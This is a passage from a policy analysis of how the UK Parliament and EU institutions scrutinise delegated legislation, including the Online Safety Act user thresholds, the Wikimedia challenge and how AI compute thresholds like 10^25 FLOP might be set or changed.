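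*Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) reports that ministers laid 904 made negative instruments in the 2019–21 session. MPs tabled prayers against 13 of these. The Commons debated eight, but five of those debates came after the 40 days had ended. The Leader of the Opposition had tabled the motion in every case but one, which came from Ian Blackford, leader of the Scottish National Party's MPs.

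After the 40 days, MPs can only move that the government revoke the instrument, and nobody has tested what legal effect such a vote would have. A government can therefore block a prayer by not allowing time to debate it within that period. In Australia, by contrast, if the government ignored a disallowance motion, the instrument would cease to have effect.

A minister can also send a negative instrument to a Delegated Legislation Committee. Even if the government loses the vote there, the instrument stays in force, because the committee votes only on whether it has "considered" the instrument.

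It is much easier to get a debate in the Lords. Any peer can table a prayer, and the House usually finds time for it. In the 2021–22 session up to 14 January 2022, peers tabled prayers against five instruments and debated three, all within the 40 days. The other two were earlier versions of one of those three.

### Why neither House can amend an instrument

Neither House can normally change a number in a rule, because the parent Act gives the minister the job of writing it. Parliament can provide otherwise in an Act, as it did in the Census Act 1920. In 1975 the Commons considered an amendment to an order made under that Act.

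Lord Newby wanted a power to amend, but Baroness Smith of Basildon, then Labour's leader in the Lords, told the Constitution Committee that members could easily use it to repeat arguments they had already had over the Act. Repeating them would take up the time delegation is supposed to save.

Colin Reid, a law professor at Dundee, suggested allowing only changes that an official certified as corrections of flaws found during scrutiny. This would allow the correction of a minister's typing error, such as 10^62 instead of 10^26, but would not let a House change the figure to 3 × 10^25 simply because it preferred that number.

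Peers have partly got around the problem by adding a reason to the motion they vote on. In February 2000 the Lords declined to approve an order on election expenses in London and called for a new one that gave candidates a free postal delivery to each household. A House that rejected a figure of 10^26 could name the figure it would accept. The minister would not have to use it, but would know which figure might pass.

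### Fatal and regret motions in the Lords

A fatal motion stops an instrument if the House agrees to it, while a regret motion records an objection and leaves the law as it is. UK Parliament's *Non-fatal motion to object to the instrument tabled (House of Lords)* lists 133 non-fatal motions, of which regret motions are the most common kind.

These motions can be specific. One in March 2026 regretted that the impact assessment for regulations on restraining and isolating pupils underestimated their cost, according to Westminster Brief's *Schools (Recording and Reporting of Seclusion and Restraint) (No. 2) (England) Regulations* (2026). Peers could use the same kind of motion, which has no equivalent in the Commons, to criticise the evidence for a compute threshold without blocking the threshold.

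Fatal motions seldom succeed. Between December 2018 and July 2025, peers rejected nine of them on draft affirmative instruments, including ones on voter identification, genetically modified organisms and foreign ownership of newspapers, according to UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)*. On 4 February 2026, peers defeated another fatal motion, on protests that interfere with national infrastructure, by 295 votes to 62, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026).

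The Lords has more legal power over instruments than over most bills. Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent, but those Acts do not cover delegated legislation, so the Commons cannot overrule the Lords' rejection of an instrument.

By convention, however, peers rarely use this power. A joint committee concluded in 2006 that the Lords should not regularly reject instruments but could do so in exceptional circumstances. Opposition peers may also worry that if they defeat the government's regulations, the other side will do the same when their own party is in government.

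A government that loses a vote can try again immediately. The most senior official of the Lords told the 2006 committee that ministers could lay a rejected affirmative instrument again if it was "slightly different", and a rejected negative one under a new title. Britain has no equivalent of Australia's six-month bar, so a minister who lost a vote on a figure of 10^26 could propose 1.1 × 10^26 the following week. The Lords could reject that too, though by 2006 it had never rejected an instrument twice.

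### How often Parliament rejects instruments

Parliament rejects very few instruments under either procedure. Between November 2023 and 8 May 2024, ministers laid 459 instruments:

| Procedure | Instruments laid |
|---|---|
| Made negative | 270 |
| Draft affirmative | 136 |
| Draft negative | 12 |
| Made affirmative | 7 |
| No vote possible, but ministers must lay the instrument | 7 |
| Super-affirmative and similar procedures | 5 |

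These figures add up to only 437. England elsewhere counts 291 made negatives, which would bring the total to 458 and account for nearly all of the difference.

On these numbers, about 31 per cent of instruments needed a vote of approval under the two affirmative procedures. The Institute for Government puts the usual share at about 25 per cent, and Kelly put it at roughly 10 per cent in 2016. The share seems to have risen, although the three sources may have counted slightly differently.

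The Commons last annulled an instrument on 24 October 1979. The government had made an order abolishing the maximum retail price of paraffin, and the Opposition's motion against it passed without a count of votes.

Most accounts say the Commons last refused an affirmative instrument on 24 July 1978, when MPs defeated a scheme for dock workers by 301 votes to 291. But a government list in Hansard (2002), the official record of debates, includes a later case from 24 July 1996, when MPs voted against a motion to approve the draft Central Railway Order. That vote was held under a special procedure for transport projects, which may be why other accounts leave it out.

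The Lords has stopped six instruments since the Second World War, counting the tax credits vote:

| Date | Subject | Procedure | Votes against the instrument | Votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 1968 | Sanctions on Southern Rhodesia | Affirmative | 193 | 184 |
| 22 February 2000 | Election expenses in London | Affirmative | 215 | 150 |
| 22 February 2000 | Election rules in London | Negative | 206 | 143 |
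| 28 March 2007 | Locations for new casinos | Affirmative | 123 | 120 |
| 3 December 2012 | Legal aid | Affirmative | 201 | 191 |
| 26 October 2015 | Tax credits | Affirmative | 307 and 289 | 277 and 272 |

This list shows why published totals differ. In 2014, before the tax credits vote, the Hansard Society published a count of 16 rejections (11 by the Commons and five by the Lords) among more than 169,000 instruments since 1950. *The dangers of delegated legislation*, from Hodder Education Magazines, reports that the former Lord Chief Justice Lord Judge gave a total of 17 in a 2016 lecture, including six by the Lords.

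The Commons figure is harder to check. The Hansard list has 17 Commons entries between 1953 and 1996, but in six of them the government itself asked MPs to reject its instruments. Two others are immigration rules, which are not statutory instruments, and one concerns a defective copy on which the Speaker refused to hold a vote, so eight entries remain.

The list also leaves out four annulments in 1951 that appear in the Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*. Adding those gives 12, or 11 without the Central Railway vote. That matches the Society's total, although its researchers may have reached it differently.

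Neither House appears to have rejected an instrument between the tax credits vote and the end of 2026, so the total number of rejections is probably still about 17, or one in every 10,000 instruments.

### The tax credits vote and the Strathclyde review

The 2015 vote is the best modern test of what happens when the Lords uses its power. The instrument was meant to cut spending on tax credits, payments to people on low incomes, by changing income thresholds and rates. The government said the cut would help it keep an election promise to reduce the welfare budget. An instrument updating a compute threshold would also change numbers.

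Ministers argued that the elected Commons should decide financial matters, and that peers should respect a promise voters had endorsed. Their opponents could point out that the government had chosen an instrument that needed the approval of both Houses. Peers passed two amendments declining to consider the regulations until the government had met certain conditions, but did not reject them outright.

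Baroness Meacher's amendment required a report that responded to analysis by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent economic research body, and considered how to reduce the harm. Baroness Hollis's amendment required such a report and three years of protection for people who would lose money. Because the regulations needed the Lords' approval, postponing the vote stopped them just as a refusal would have. The government delayed the regulations and then abandoned them.

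It also asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords, to review the House's powers over instruments. He considered removing the Lords from the process altogether, or keeping its veto on the understanding that peers would not use it. He preferred a new procedure, set out in the *Strathclyde Review* (2015), in which the Lords could ask the Commons to think again but the Commons could then "vote a second time and insist on its primacy".

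Four parliamentary committees concluded that neither the review nor the tax credits vote justified such a change. The Constitution Committee thought the problem was Parliament's control over ministers, and that the government had been wrong to ask Strathclyde about the balance between the two Houses instead. In December 2016 the government said it would not legislate for his proposal in that session, and the Lords still has its veto.

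The vote shows that the Lords can defeat a government on a policy it cares about and make it abandon that policy. But the government responded by threatening the House's powers, which may have deterred peers from doing so again. They have voted down every fatal motion on a draft affirmative instrument in Parliament's list since 2018.

### The committees and what each may consider

Two Lords committees examine a bill's delegated powers before it becomes law. The Constitution Committee considers whether the bill gives ministers too much power. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee also considers whether the procedure attached to each power is strong enough. It published 26 reports in 2024–25, according to UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?*. If an AI bill proposed the negative procedure for a compute threshold, this committee could recommend the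 affirmative procedure while Parliament could still amend the bill.

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses, checks the legal and technical quality of instruments. It can report an instrument if the minister may lack the power to make it, if it seems to apply retrospectively without authority, or if the drafting is defective or unclear. It cannot question the policy behind an instrument.

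The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and reported 138 of them, about 10 per cent, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*. It found defective drafting in 49 cases and doubted the minister's legal power in 21. It reported two of the 33 instruments from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which would be a likely source of AI regulations, and eight of the 22 from the Ministry of Defence.

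The Lords also has a Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which examines policy. It can draw the House's attention to an instrument if the instrument is politically important, if circumstances have changed since Parliament passed the parent Act, or if the instrument may not achieve its aim. In October 2026 the committee did this for three instruments, including draft regulations for a database of privately rented homes, according to its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026).

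Unlike the Australian Senate's scrutiny committee, this committee could ask whether a threshold of 10^26 would identify dangerous models. It meets weekly, so it should normally be able to report on a negative instrument within the 40 days. The Commons has no equivalent, so MPs who wanted advice on the threshold would have to read the Lords committee's report or find their own experts.

Under a few Acts, committees can also recommend moving a proposed negative instrument to the affirmative procedure. Parliament introduced this "sifting" for Brexit instruments in 2018. By mid-November that year the Lords committee had recommended the change for six of 61 proposals, and a Commons committee for 11 of 68. The government had accepted ten of these recommendations, many of them about the same instruments, and rejected none. If an AI Act used the same method, routine changes could go through quickly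 while a tenfold increase went to a vote.

None of these committees can do much about a change that a minister makes without an instrument. In September 2026 the Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examined the Home Secretary's power to make exceptions to the immigration rules. Its *Twelfth Report* found that using the power could have much the same effect as a formal rule change, but that the government did not have to tell Parliament. The committee wrote to the Home Office for an explanation. A minister responsible for AI who had a similar power could exempt a company from testing without changing the threshold.

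### Rubber stamp or quiet correction?

The Constitution Committee concluded in 2018 that, without a real risk of defeat or any chance to amend, Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping" instruments. Debate lengths support this. The median Commons debate on affirmative instruments in 2019–21 lasted 20 minutes, according to Vangimalla and West, and 37 of these debates ended within ten minutes. The median in the Lords was 46 minutes.

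An instrument can also go undebated in the Commons even when many MPs consider it important. Fowler (2023), in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, reports that this happened to two contentious instruments in early 2023. One concerned trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and the other the Scottish Parliament's bill on gender recognition.

Defenders of the system reply that the number of defeats is a poor measure of scrutiny, because ministers can withdraw or replace a faulty instrument before anyone votes on it. Ministers withdrew seven of the 459 instruments they laid between November 2023 and May 2024, and laid six of those seven again.

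The evidence is stronger for earlier corrections. Departments routinely send draft affirmative instruments to the lawyers of the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments before laying them. Of the 138 instruments the committee reported in 2024–26, only one was a draft affirmative, even though such drafts make up a large share of what ministers lay. The lawyers also write to departments about small errors instead of reporting them.

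Such checks can come too late for negative instruments, which may already be in force. Garden Court Chambers, a group of barristers, told the Constitution Committee about a mistake in housing regulations in 2016. The joint committee found it two weeks after the regulations took effect.

This evidence shows that the system corrects legal mistakes, but not that Parliament often changes policy. The committee's lawyers could tell a minister that an AI Act did not allow a threshold of 10^26, but not that the figure was too high. The seven withdrawals were only 1.5 per cent of the instruments laid, and the figures do not show whether any withdrawal involved a change of policy. Ministers may also drop ideas because they expect opposition in the Lords, but such decisions would leave little public record.

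Members seem to pay more attention to instruments they chose to debate. The median debate on made negative instruments in 2019–21 lasted 70 minutes in the Commons, more than three times as long as the median for affirmative ones. Vangimalla and West argued that Parliament spends time on uncontroversial affirmative instruments because the rules require it, while MPs struggle to get timely debates on negative ones that worry them. The parent Act may have fixed the procedure years before anyone knew which changes would be controversial. If an AI Act required the affirmative procedure for every change to a threshold, MPs would have to approve even a small technical correction. Under the negative procedure, they might not get to debate a tenfold increase until it was too late to annul it.

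## United Kingdom: online safety thresholds and new powers over AI, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 the British Parliament approved the thresholds that determine which internet companies have the heaviest duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. They are probably the closest thing Britain has to a compute threshold, though they are based on numbers of users instead of FLOP. A regulator recommended them, a minister adopted them, and each House could accept or reject them but not change them.

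### Thresholds for the largest services

The Act requires every service it covers to deal with illegal content. It adds further duties for three categories of service and leaves ministers to define the categories. The UK Government's Threshold Conditions Regulations (2025) set these conditions:

| Category | Kind of service | Monthly UK users | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first route | User-to-user | More than 34 million | Uses a content recommender system |
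| 1, second route | User-to-user | More than 7 million | Uses a content recommender system and lets users forward or share content |
| 2A | Search engine | More than 7 million | Is not a specialised search tool that relies on another company's results |
| 2B | User-to-user | More than 3 million | Offers private direct messages |

A user-to-user service is one where people can come across material that other users have posted. A content recommender system is any system whose algorithms determine or affect how people come across that material, so the term could cover much more than a TikTok feed. The number of users is a monthly average over six months.

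Category 1 services have the most duties. Among other things, they must let adults filter out users who have not verified their identity, protect journalism and political debate, and publish annual transparency reports.

In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, Mr Justice Johnson (2025) later described how ministers arrived at the figures. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had to research how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. It found that recommender systems and sharing functions mattered most, and mattered more on services with more users. It then recommended thresholds of 34 million and 7 million users, about 50 and 10 per cent of the population, and estimated that 12 to 16 services would meet them. Choosing round percentages was a matter of "regulatory judgement", as choosing between a compute threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26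 FLOP would be.

### How ministers chose the figures

In March 2024 the Conservative Secretary of State worried that, under Ofcom's advice, Category 1 would include Amazon but not Pornhub, and would miss small but risky services. Officials replied that the category was meant for services with a significant influence on public debate, and that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and child safety. By late May she had agreed to follow the advice.

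After Labour won the July election, its ministers worried about including services such as Google Maps and eBay. Officials had also looked for a way to leave out Wikipedia. They considered exempting charities, services without paid advertising, and services whose recommender systems were not "integral" to them. They advised against all three exemptions because a narrower definition might create loopholes unless Ofcom did more research first. But Ofcom said it had no legal power to do that research until the first regulations were in force.

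Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior minister, agreed "reluctantly", writing that "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act". Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State, approved the figures in September.

The Act therefore required ministers to set the thresholds before the regulator could collect the evidence it wanted. An AI Act would have the same flaw if it let a regulator demand data on training runs only after a minister had set the first compute threshold.

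The dates below come from Johnson and from UK Parliament's record of the instrument:

| Date | Event | Days after Ofcom's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Ofcom advises the Secretary of State | 0 |
| 25 March 2024 | Ofcom publishes the advice | 25 |
| 17 September 2024 | The Secretary of State approves the figures | 201 |
| 16 December 2024 | The government lays draft regulations | 291 |
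| 4 February 2025 | A Commons committee debates them | 341 |
| 12 February 2025 | The Commons approves them | 349 |
| 24 February 2025 | The Lords approves them | 361 |
| 27 February 2025 | The regulations take effect | 364 |
| July 2026 | Ofcom publishes the register of services | More than 850 |

Parliament had the draft for 70 days, including the Christmas break. Ministers and officials took 291 days to produce it, partly because of the election, and Ofcom took more than 16 months to apply the regulations. The affirmative procedure therefore caused only a small part of the delay.

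### The small services that the thresholds left out

Many MPs and peers wanted Category 1 to include small websites that promote suicide, self-harm or racial hatred, and thought they had already won this argument. In July 2023 the Lords passed an amendment from Baroness Morgan of Cotes that changed one word of the bill to "or", so that a threshold could depend on the number of users or on what a service lets them do, instead of having to depend on both. The government of the day accepted the change, and its minister told the Lords that the Secretary of State could now choose either factor or both.

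The 2025 regulations nevertheless set a minimum number of users for every category. When a Commons committee debated them on 4 February, the minister, Feryal Clark, said that the Secretary of State had no power to include small but risky sites (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She added that he had to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads.

Sir Jeremy Wright, a former Attorney General, replied that a factor the minister had to consider was not necessarily the only criterion, and that Ofcom's advice was only advice. Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party asked which part of the Act constrained the minister. Clark said the Secretary of State could depart from Ofcom's advice under the Act if he published his reasons, but that the spread of content was the "core consideration". She promised to send Blackman a fuller legal explanation, which Blackman said would come too late.

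Three weeks later, Baroness Jones gave the Lords a more practical reason. She accepted that the Morgan amendment allowed thresholds to be set without a minimum number of users, but said the government had not found "a workable and robust condition" for small, risky services, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The government also feared including hundreds of small, low-risk services.

Her explanation is more convincing than Clark's, since Wright was surely right about the words of the Act. Even the government misdescribed the law. In *Lord Vallance to Lord Clement Jones*, Lord Vallance (2025) had to correct his statement to the Lords that Category 1 "was for large sites with many users". He should have said that it was about how easily, quickly and widely content spreads.

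The alternatives also had problems. Blackman wanted every service with livestreaming in Category 1, which would have included many harmless ones. Baroness Morgan and others had suggested including services that a coroner or Ofcom had linked to a death, but the government said the Act did not let ministers delegate that decision.

A compute threshold could cause the same argument. A small model trained on pathogen data might be more dangerous than a much larger general one. Legislators might write an Act that allows for this, and the minister might still make regulations that depend on FLOP alone because it is easier to measure.

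Another problem, raised by the Ulster Unionist MP Robin Swann, was that a platform could remove some of its users to bring its six-month average below the limit. An AI developer could similarly avoid a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24.

### What each House could do about it

The Commons committee debated the regulations for more than 80 minutes, about four times the usual length for an affirmative instrument in 2019–21. It then voted by ten to three that it had considered them. All ten votes in favour came from Labour MPs. Two Liberal Democrats and Swann voted against, and the Conservatives said they would not oppose the regulations.

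Blackman and Wright had both worked on the Act for years, but they could not vote in the committee because the whips had not put them on it. Two committee members, one of whom voted against the regulations, said they did not know the Act in detail. On 12 February the full House approved the regulations by 320 votes to 178, according to Beyond the Vote (2025).

In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, moved a regret amendment asking the government to withdraw the regulations and write a new definition of Category 1. Peers passed it by 86 votes to 55, with support from 50 Liberal Democrats, 16 Conservatives and three Labour peers (UK Parliament, 2025). The amendment had no legal effect, and the House approved the regulations the same day. Kyle signed them unchanged two days later.

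The Lords could have refused approval instead, but peers who wanted the regulations to cover more services had good reason not to. These were the first regulations under the power, so there was no earlier threshold to apply if the Lords rejected them. No service would have had Category 1 duties until the government produced another set.

Lord Clement-Jones also warned that Category 1 might include Wikipedia. He asked whether a minor recommender system anywhere on a site would be enough, what counted as sharing, and how Ofcom would count users. Peers had therefore found the main weaknesses in the drafting before they approved it, but they could not try to fix them because they had no power to amend. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, took the questions to court instead.

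### The Wikimedia challenge

About 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month, well over the threshold of 7 million. Most of them only look things up, so posts do not spread there as they do on social media. But volunteer moderators use the New Pages Feed, a tool in which algorithms sort new articles for checking. The feed might count as a content recommender system under a literal reading of the regulations.

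The foundation was most worried about having to let users filter out people who had not verified their identity. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and a single sentence may have a dozen anonymous authors, so removing their contributions could leave articles that made no sense. The foundation said it might have to turn away about three-quarters of its British readers to avoid Category 1.

The foundation and an anonymous volunteer editor argued that:

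- the Secretary of State had not properly considered how recommender and sharing functions affect the spread of content, as the Act required
- the thresholds were irrational because they covered services on which content did not spread in this way
- applying the duties to Wikipedia would breach rights to privacy, free expression and association
- it was discriminatory to treat a charity like a large social media company

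Johnson ruled against them on 11 August 2025. On the first point, he held that the Act required only a general assessment across a vast number of services, and that the Secretary of State did not have to work out how each function operated on each site.

On the second, Johnson accepted that the thresholds were imperfect, but said ministers had known this and nobody had proposed "a worked-through better alternative". A minister may reasonably choose a broad rule that covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. He agreed that such rules are more common when officials must make a very large number of decisions, whereas fewer than 20 services were likely to be in Category 1. But Parliament had chosen general conditions instead of letting Ofcom pick services one by one.

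The judge did not let the human rights and discrimination arguments proceed. Claimants under the Human Rights Act must show that they are victims of a breach, and neither side had asked him to decide whether the regulations covered Wikipedia. He added that his ruling did not give ministers and Ofcom "a green light" to impede Wikipedia's operations. If Ofcom put Wikipedia in Category 1, the foundation could challenge that decision. If the duties then made it impossible for Wikipedia to operate, the Secretary of State might have to consider amending the regulations or granting an exemption.

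### What a court can review after Parliament has approved a threshold

Johnson held that the court could review the decision on the regulations despite the approval of both Houses and Ofcom's expertise, but that these were reasons for caution before calling it irrational. He noted that if the reasoning had a basic flaw, the regulator, experienced officials and two Secretaries of State had all apparently missed it.

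Parliament's approval is weak evidence that the details of the regulations were sound. Peers had identified the same problems with Wikipedia but approved the regulations anyway, since they could only accept or reject the whole instrument. If courts treat such a vote as support for every number and definition, it gives the minister some legal protection even though members could not correct any of them.

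A British court could review whether the minister had the power to set a compute threshold, considered what the Act required, reasoned logically and respected human rights. It would be very unlikely to decide that 3 × 10^25 FLOP was a better threshold than 10^25. The developer of Model B, which was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, might win by showing that the minister had ignored a factor listed in the Act, but probably not by showing that its model was harmless.

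Such a developer would at least find it easier than Wikimedia did to show that the rule affected it, because it would know roughly how much computation it had used. But a court would have much less to check if an AI Act let the minister set whatever threshold seemed appropriate, instead of listing factors to consider as the Online Safety Act did.

### The register of July 2026

The ruling left the thresholds unchanged but affected Ofcom's timetable. Ofcom had expected to publish its register of services in summer 2025, but its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025) moved publication to summer 2026 so that companies could first comment on Ofcom's decisions.

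Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published in July 2026, lists 11 services in Category 1, including Facebook, TikTok, Reddit, WhatsApp and Roblox. This is one fewer than the low end of Ofcom's 2024 estimate. Pornhub is in Category 2B, so it is not subject to the heaviest duties, as the Secretary of State had feared in March 2024. Amazon, which she had expected to be in Category 1, is not on the register, and neither is any suicide forum. Ofcom explained in its *FAQs* (2026) that it could not add a service with too few users, however risky, though it could still act against illegal content there.

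Wikipedia is only on a separate list of "emerging" services, which have no extra duties. Ofcom put it there because it has at least 25.5 million users, three-quarters of the higher threshold. Since that is far above the lower threshold of 7 million, Ofcom must have decided that Wikipedia lacked a recommender system, a sharing function or both, as the regulations define them. The foundation was relieved, but told The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, that it remained vulnerable if Ofcom reconsidered.

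The regulator therefore settled the dispute that had most troubled the Lords by interpreting a definition, and neither House had a vote on that interpretation. An AI regulator would have similar discretion if an Act did not say whether fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counts towards a compute threshold.

The register also lists ChatGPT's search function in Category 2A, alongside Google Search and Bing, because it is a search engine with more than 7 million UK users. The duties apply only to that function, and Ofcom has made no finding that they cover the rest of the chatbot.

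The heaviest duties did not yet apply at the end of 2026, and many of them cannot apply until Ofcom has codes of practice in force. Ofcom's consultations on the codes closed on 2 October 2026, and the government had told the court not to expect the codes before 2027. A company that appeals against its place on the register can also have its extra duties suspended until the tribunal decides.

The thresholds may be slow to change. The Secretary of State can amend them at any time but must first get further advice from Ofcom. The Act also requires a review of the whole system between two and five years after its main provisions take effect. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department that had written the regulations and divided its work between two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026).

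### The power to bring chatbots into online safety law

The Online Safety Act covers only some AI chatbots. According to Osborne Clarke, a chatbot generally falls outside the Act if users can talk only to the chatbot and it does not search multiple websites or databases or produce pornography. In March 2026 ministers proposed a new clause in the Crime and Policing Bill to close this gap. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act applied unevenly to AI services that answered only from their underlying model.

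According to the law firm Wiggin, the resulting Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations for "minimising or mitigating the risk of harms" from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services in certain serious offences. Tech Policy Press reported in *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* that the proposed clause would allow regulations to amend any provision of the Online Safety Act for this purpose. This makes it a very broad Henry VIII power, though a minister could not use it to regulate every danger from AI.

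The regulations will almost certainly need the approval of both Houses. Powers to amend an Act normally require it, and the Act's reporting deadline refers to laying "draft regulations", the first step in the draft affirmative procedure. But if a minister used one instrument to define the AI services covered, impose a dozen duties on them and set a size threshold, members would again have a single vote on all of it.

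The government also asked for the power late. The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee published its *33rd Report* (2025), on the powers in the bill, on 16 September 2025, more than five months before ministers explained the AI clause to peers. The government published a supplementary *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) on 2 March to justify the powers it was adding. Peers were debating these powers by 18 March, so they had little time to examine them. The Hansard Society drew attention to the timing and breadth of this power and of another, in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, to restrict children's access to social media and the internet.

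In the debate on 18 March, a crossbench peer (one who belongs to no party) complained that instruments under the Online Safety Act had come with poor explanations. He called the proposals "Henry VIII powers, to the power of 10" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). One critic told Tech Policy Press that the problem was using such wide-ranging powers to regulate chatbots. The government could answer that AI services change faster than Parliament can pass Acts. That is a good reason to let ministers update a definition, but a weaker reason to let them rewrite any part of the Act.

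The Act's deadline for a progress report does not oblige the minister to make regulations. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 is stricter about one of its powers, requiring ministers to lay the first regulations within 12 months of a progress statement. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and lay the regulations six months later, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*.

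The same Act lets ministers change the age at which children can consent to online services' use of their data, but only to an age between 13 and 16. Parliament could limit a compute threshold in the same way, for example by letting a minister choose any figure between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

### When a human decision counts

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives ministers a narrower power over AI. Under UK data protection law, people have extra safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them, such as refusing a loan, without "meaningful human involvement". For example, they can contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. The Act lets the Secretary of State specify by regulations when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Both Houses must approve the regulations.

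Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 500 loans a day, and an employee confirms each refusal after a few seconds. If regulations treated this as meaningful human involvement, the bank's customers would lose the safeguards. The effect would be much like removing credit scoring from a high-risk list, although the regulations might appear only to clarify a phrase.

Before voting on such a change, members would need to know how many decisions it affected and how often employees overruled the software.

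### Sandboxes and the Holmes bill

In May 2026 the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would give a legal basis to regulatory "sandboxes". In a sandbox, a regulator temporarily relaxes rules so that a company can test a new product, including an AI product, in real conditions. Osborne Clarke described the plan in outline. Its effect will depend largely on who can relax which rules, and for how long.

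If ministers had to make regulations to create each sandbox, Parliament could vote on those regulations. If a regulator could admit companies to a sandbox under a general power, it might exempt model B's developer from testing for a year without changing the compute threshold, and neither House would have an instrument to reject.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, included sandboxes in a more general AI bill, which he introduced in 2023 and again in March 2025. The bill would have created an AI Authority and set principles for regulators. It never became law, but it proposed controls on regulations made under it.

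Ministers would have needed a vote in both Houses to change the authority's functions, abolish it, change the principles, or make regulations that created an offence or imposed a fee or fine. Other regulations, which could have included the details of a requirement for businesses to appoint an AI officer, would have gone through the negative procedure.

This was a sensible way to reserve votes for regulations that could punish people, but it might not have guaranteed a vote on a threshold. A minister could put the penalties in one set of regulations and the threshold for facing them in another. Both Houses would then have to approve the penalties, but a later change to the threshold that exempted most companies could become law without a debate.

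## European Union: the AI Act's compute threshold and high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold already in force. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold and some other parts of the Act through a delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers represent the member states, can each veto a delegated act before it takes effect. Neither had vetoed a change to the threshold by early December 2026, apparently because the Commission had not tried to change it.

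### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Developers of models in this class must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. They must also meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

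Raising the threshold to 10^26 would end the presumption for two of the four imaginary models, B and C, but their developers might still have the same duties. The Commission could still find that either model had high-impact capabilities, or designate it individually. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52 by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

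*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the compute threshold will probably matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives the Commission a cut-off. Without one, officials would have to decide which of hundreds of models to evaluate.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, whereas many Australian and British powers merely allow a minister to act. But the Commission judges when an amendment is necessary, and the article has no deadline. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the article also has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

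### Adding to the high-risk list

The Act's high-risk list, Annex III, names uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use by delegated act if the use falls within one of these areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*. The risk must also be at least as great as that from uses already on the list.

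Tenant screening would test the first condition. Housing is not one of the eight areas, so the Commission would have to argue that renting a home counts as an "essential private service". If that argument failed, only a new EU law could add tenant screening to the list. A software company could enforce this limit in court even if neither Parliament nor the Council voted to object.

The Commission can also remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk, according to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.6-7*, a summary by the compliance firm The Art of Service. The removal must not reduce the overall level of protection. If the Commission removed credit scoring, a court could therefore ask whether borrowers had lost protection that no other rule provided.

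Another article requires the Commission to assess the high-risk list every year and report its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Act does not require this for the compute threshold, although the threshold is likely to go out of date faster.

The Commission may not be able to use Article 7 yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the part of the Act that contains it, and according to the Future of Life Institute, that part will apply from 2 December 2027. By then, more than three years of the Commission's first five-year term of delegated power will have passed.

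### How Parliament or the Council can object

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. It must then send the act to Parliament and the Council at the same time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*. Under Article 97, the two institutions have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act takes effect without a vote if neither objects, and it can take effect sooner if both say early that they will not object.

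The EU's treaties make an objection hard to pass. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority, which must include governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of that population, so with a few allies they could stop the Council from objecting to a higher threshold.

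The procedure differs from Australian disallowance on almost every point that would matter for a change from 10^25 to 10^26:

| | Australian disallowance | Objection under Article 97 |
|---|---|---|
| When does the new figure apply? | Usually the day after registration | After three to six months, unless both institutions clear it sooner |
| Who can block it? | A majority of those voting in either house | A majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council |
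| What if a motion never reaches a vote? | The instrument ends | The act takes effect |
| Can they reject one part? | Yes, a single provision | No, only the whole act |
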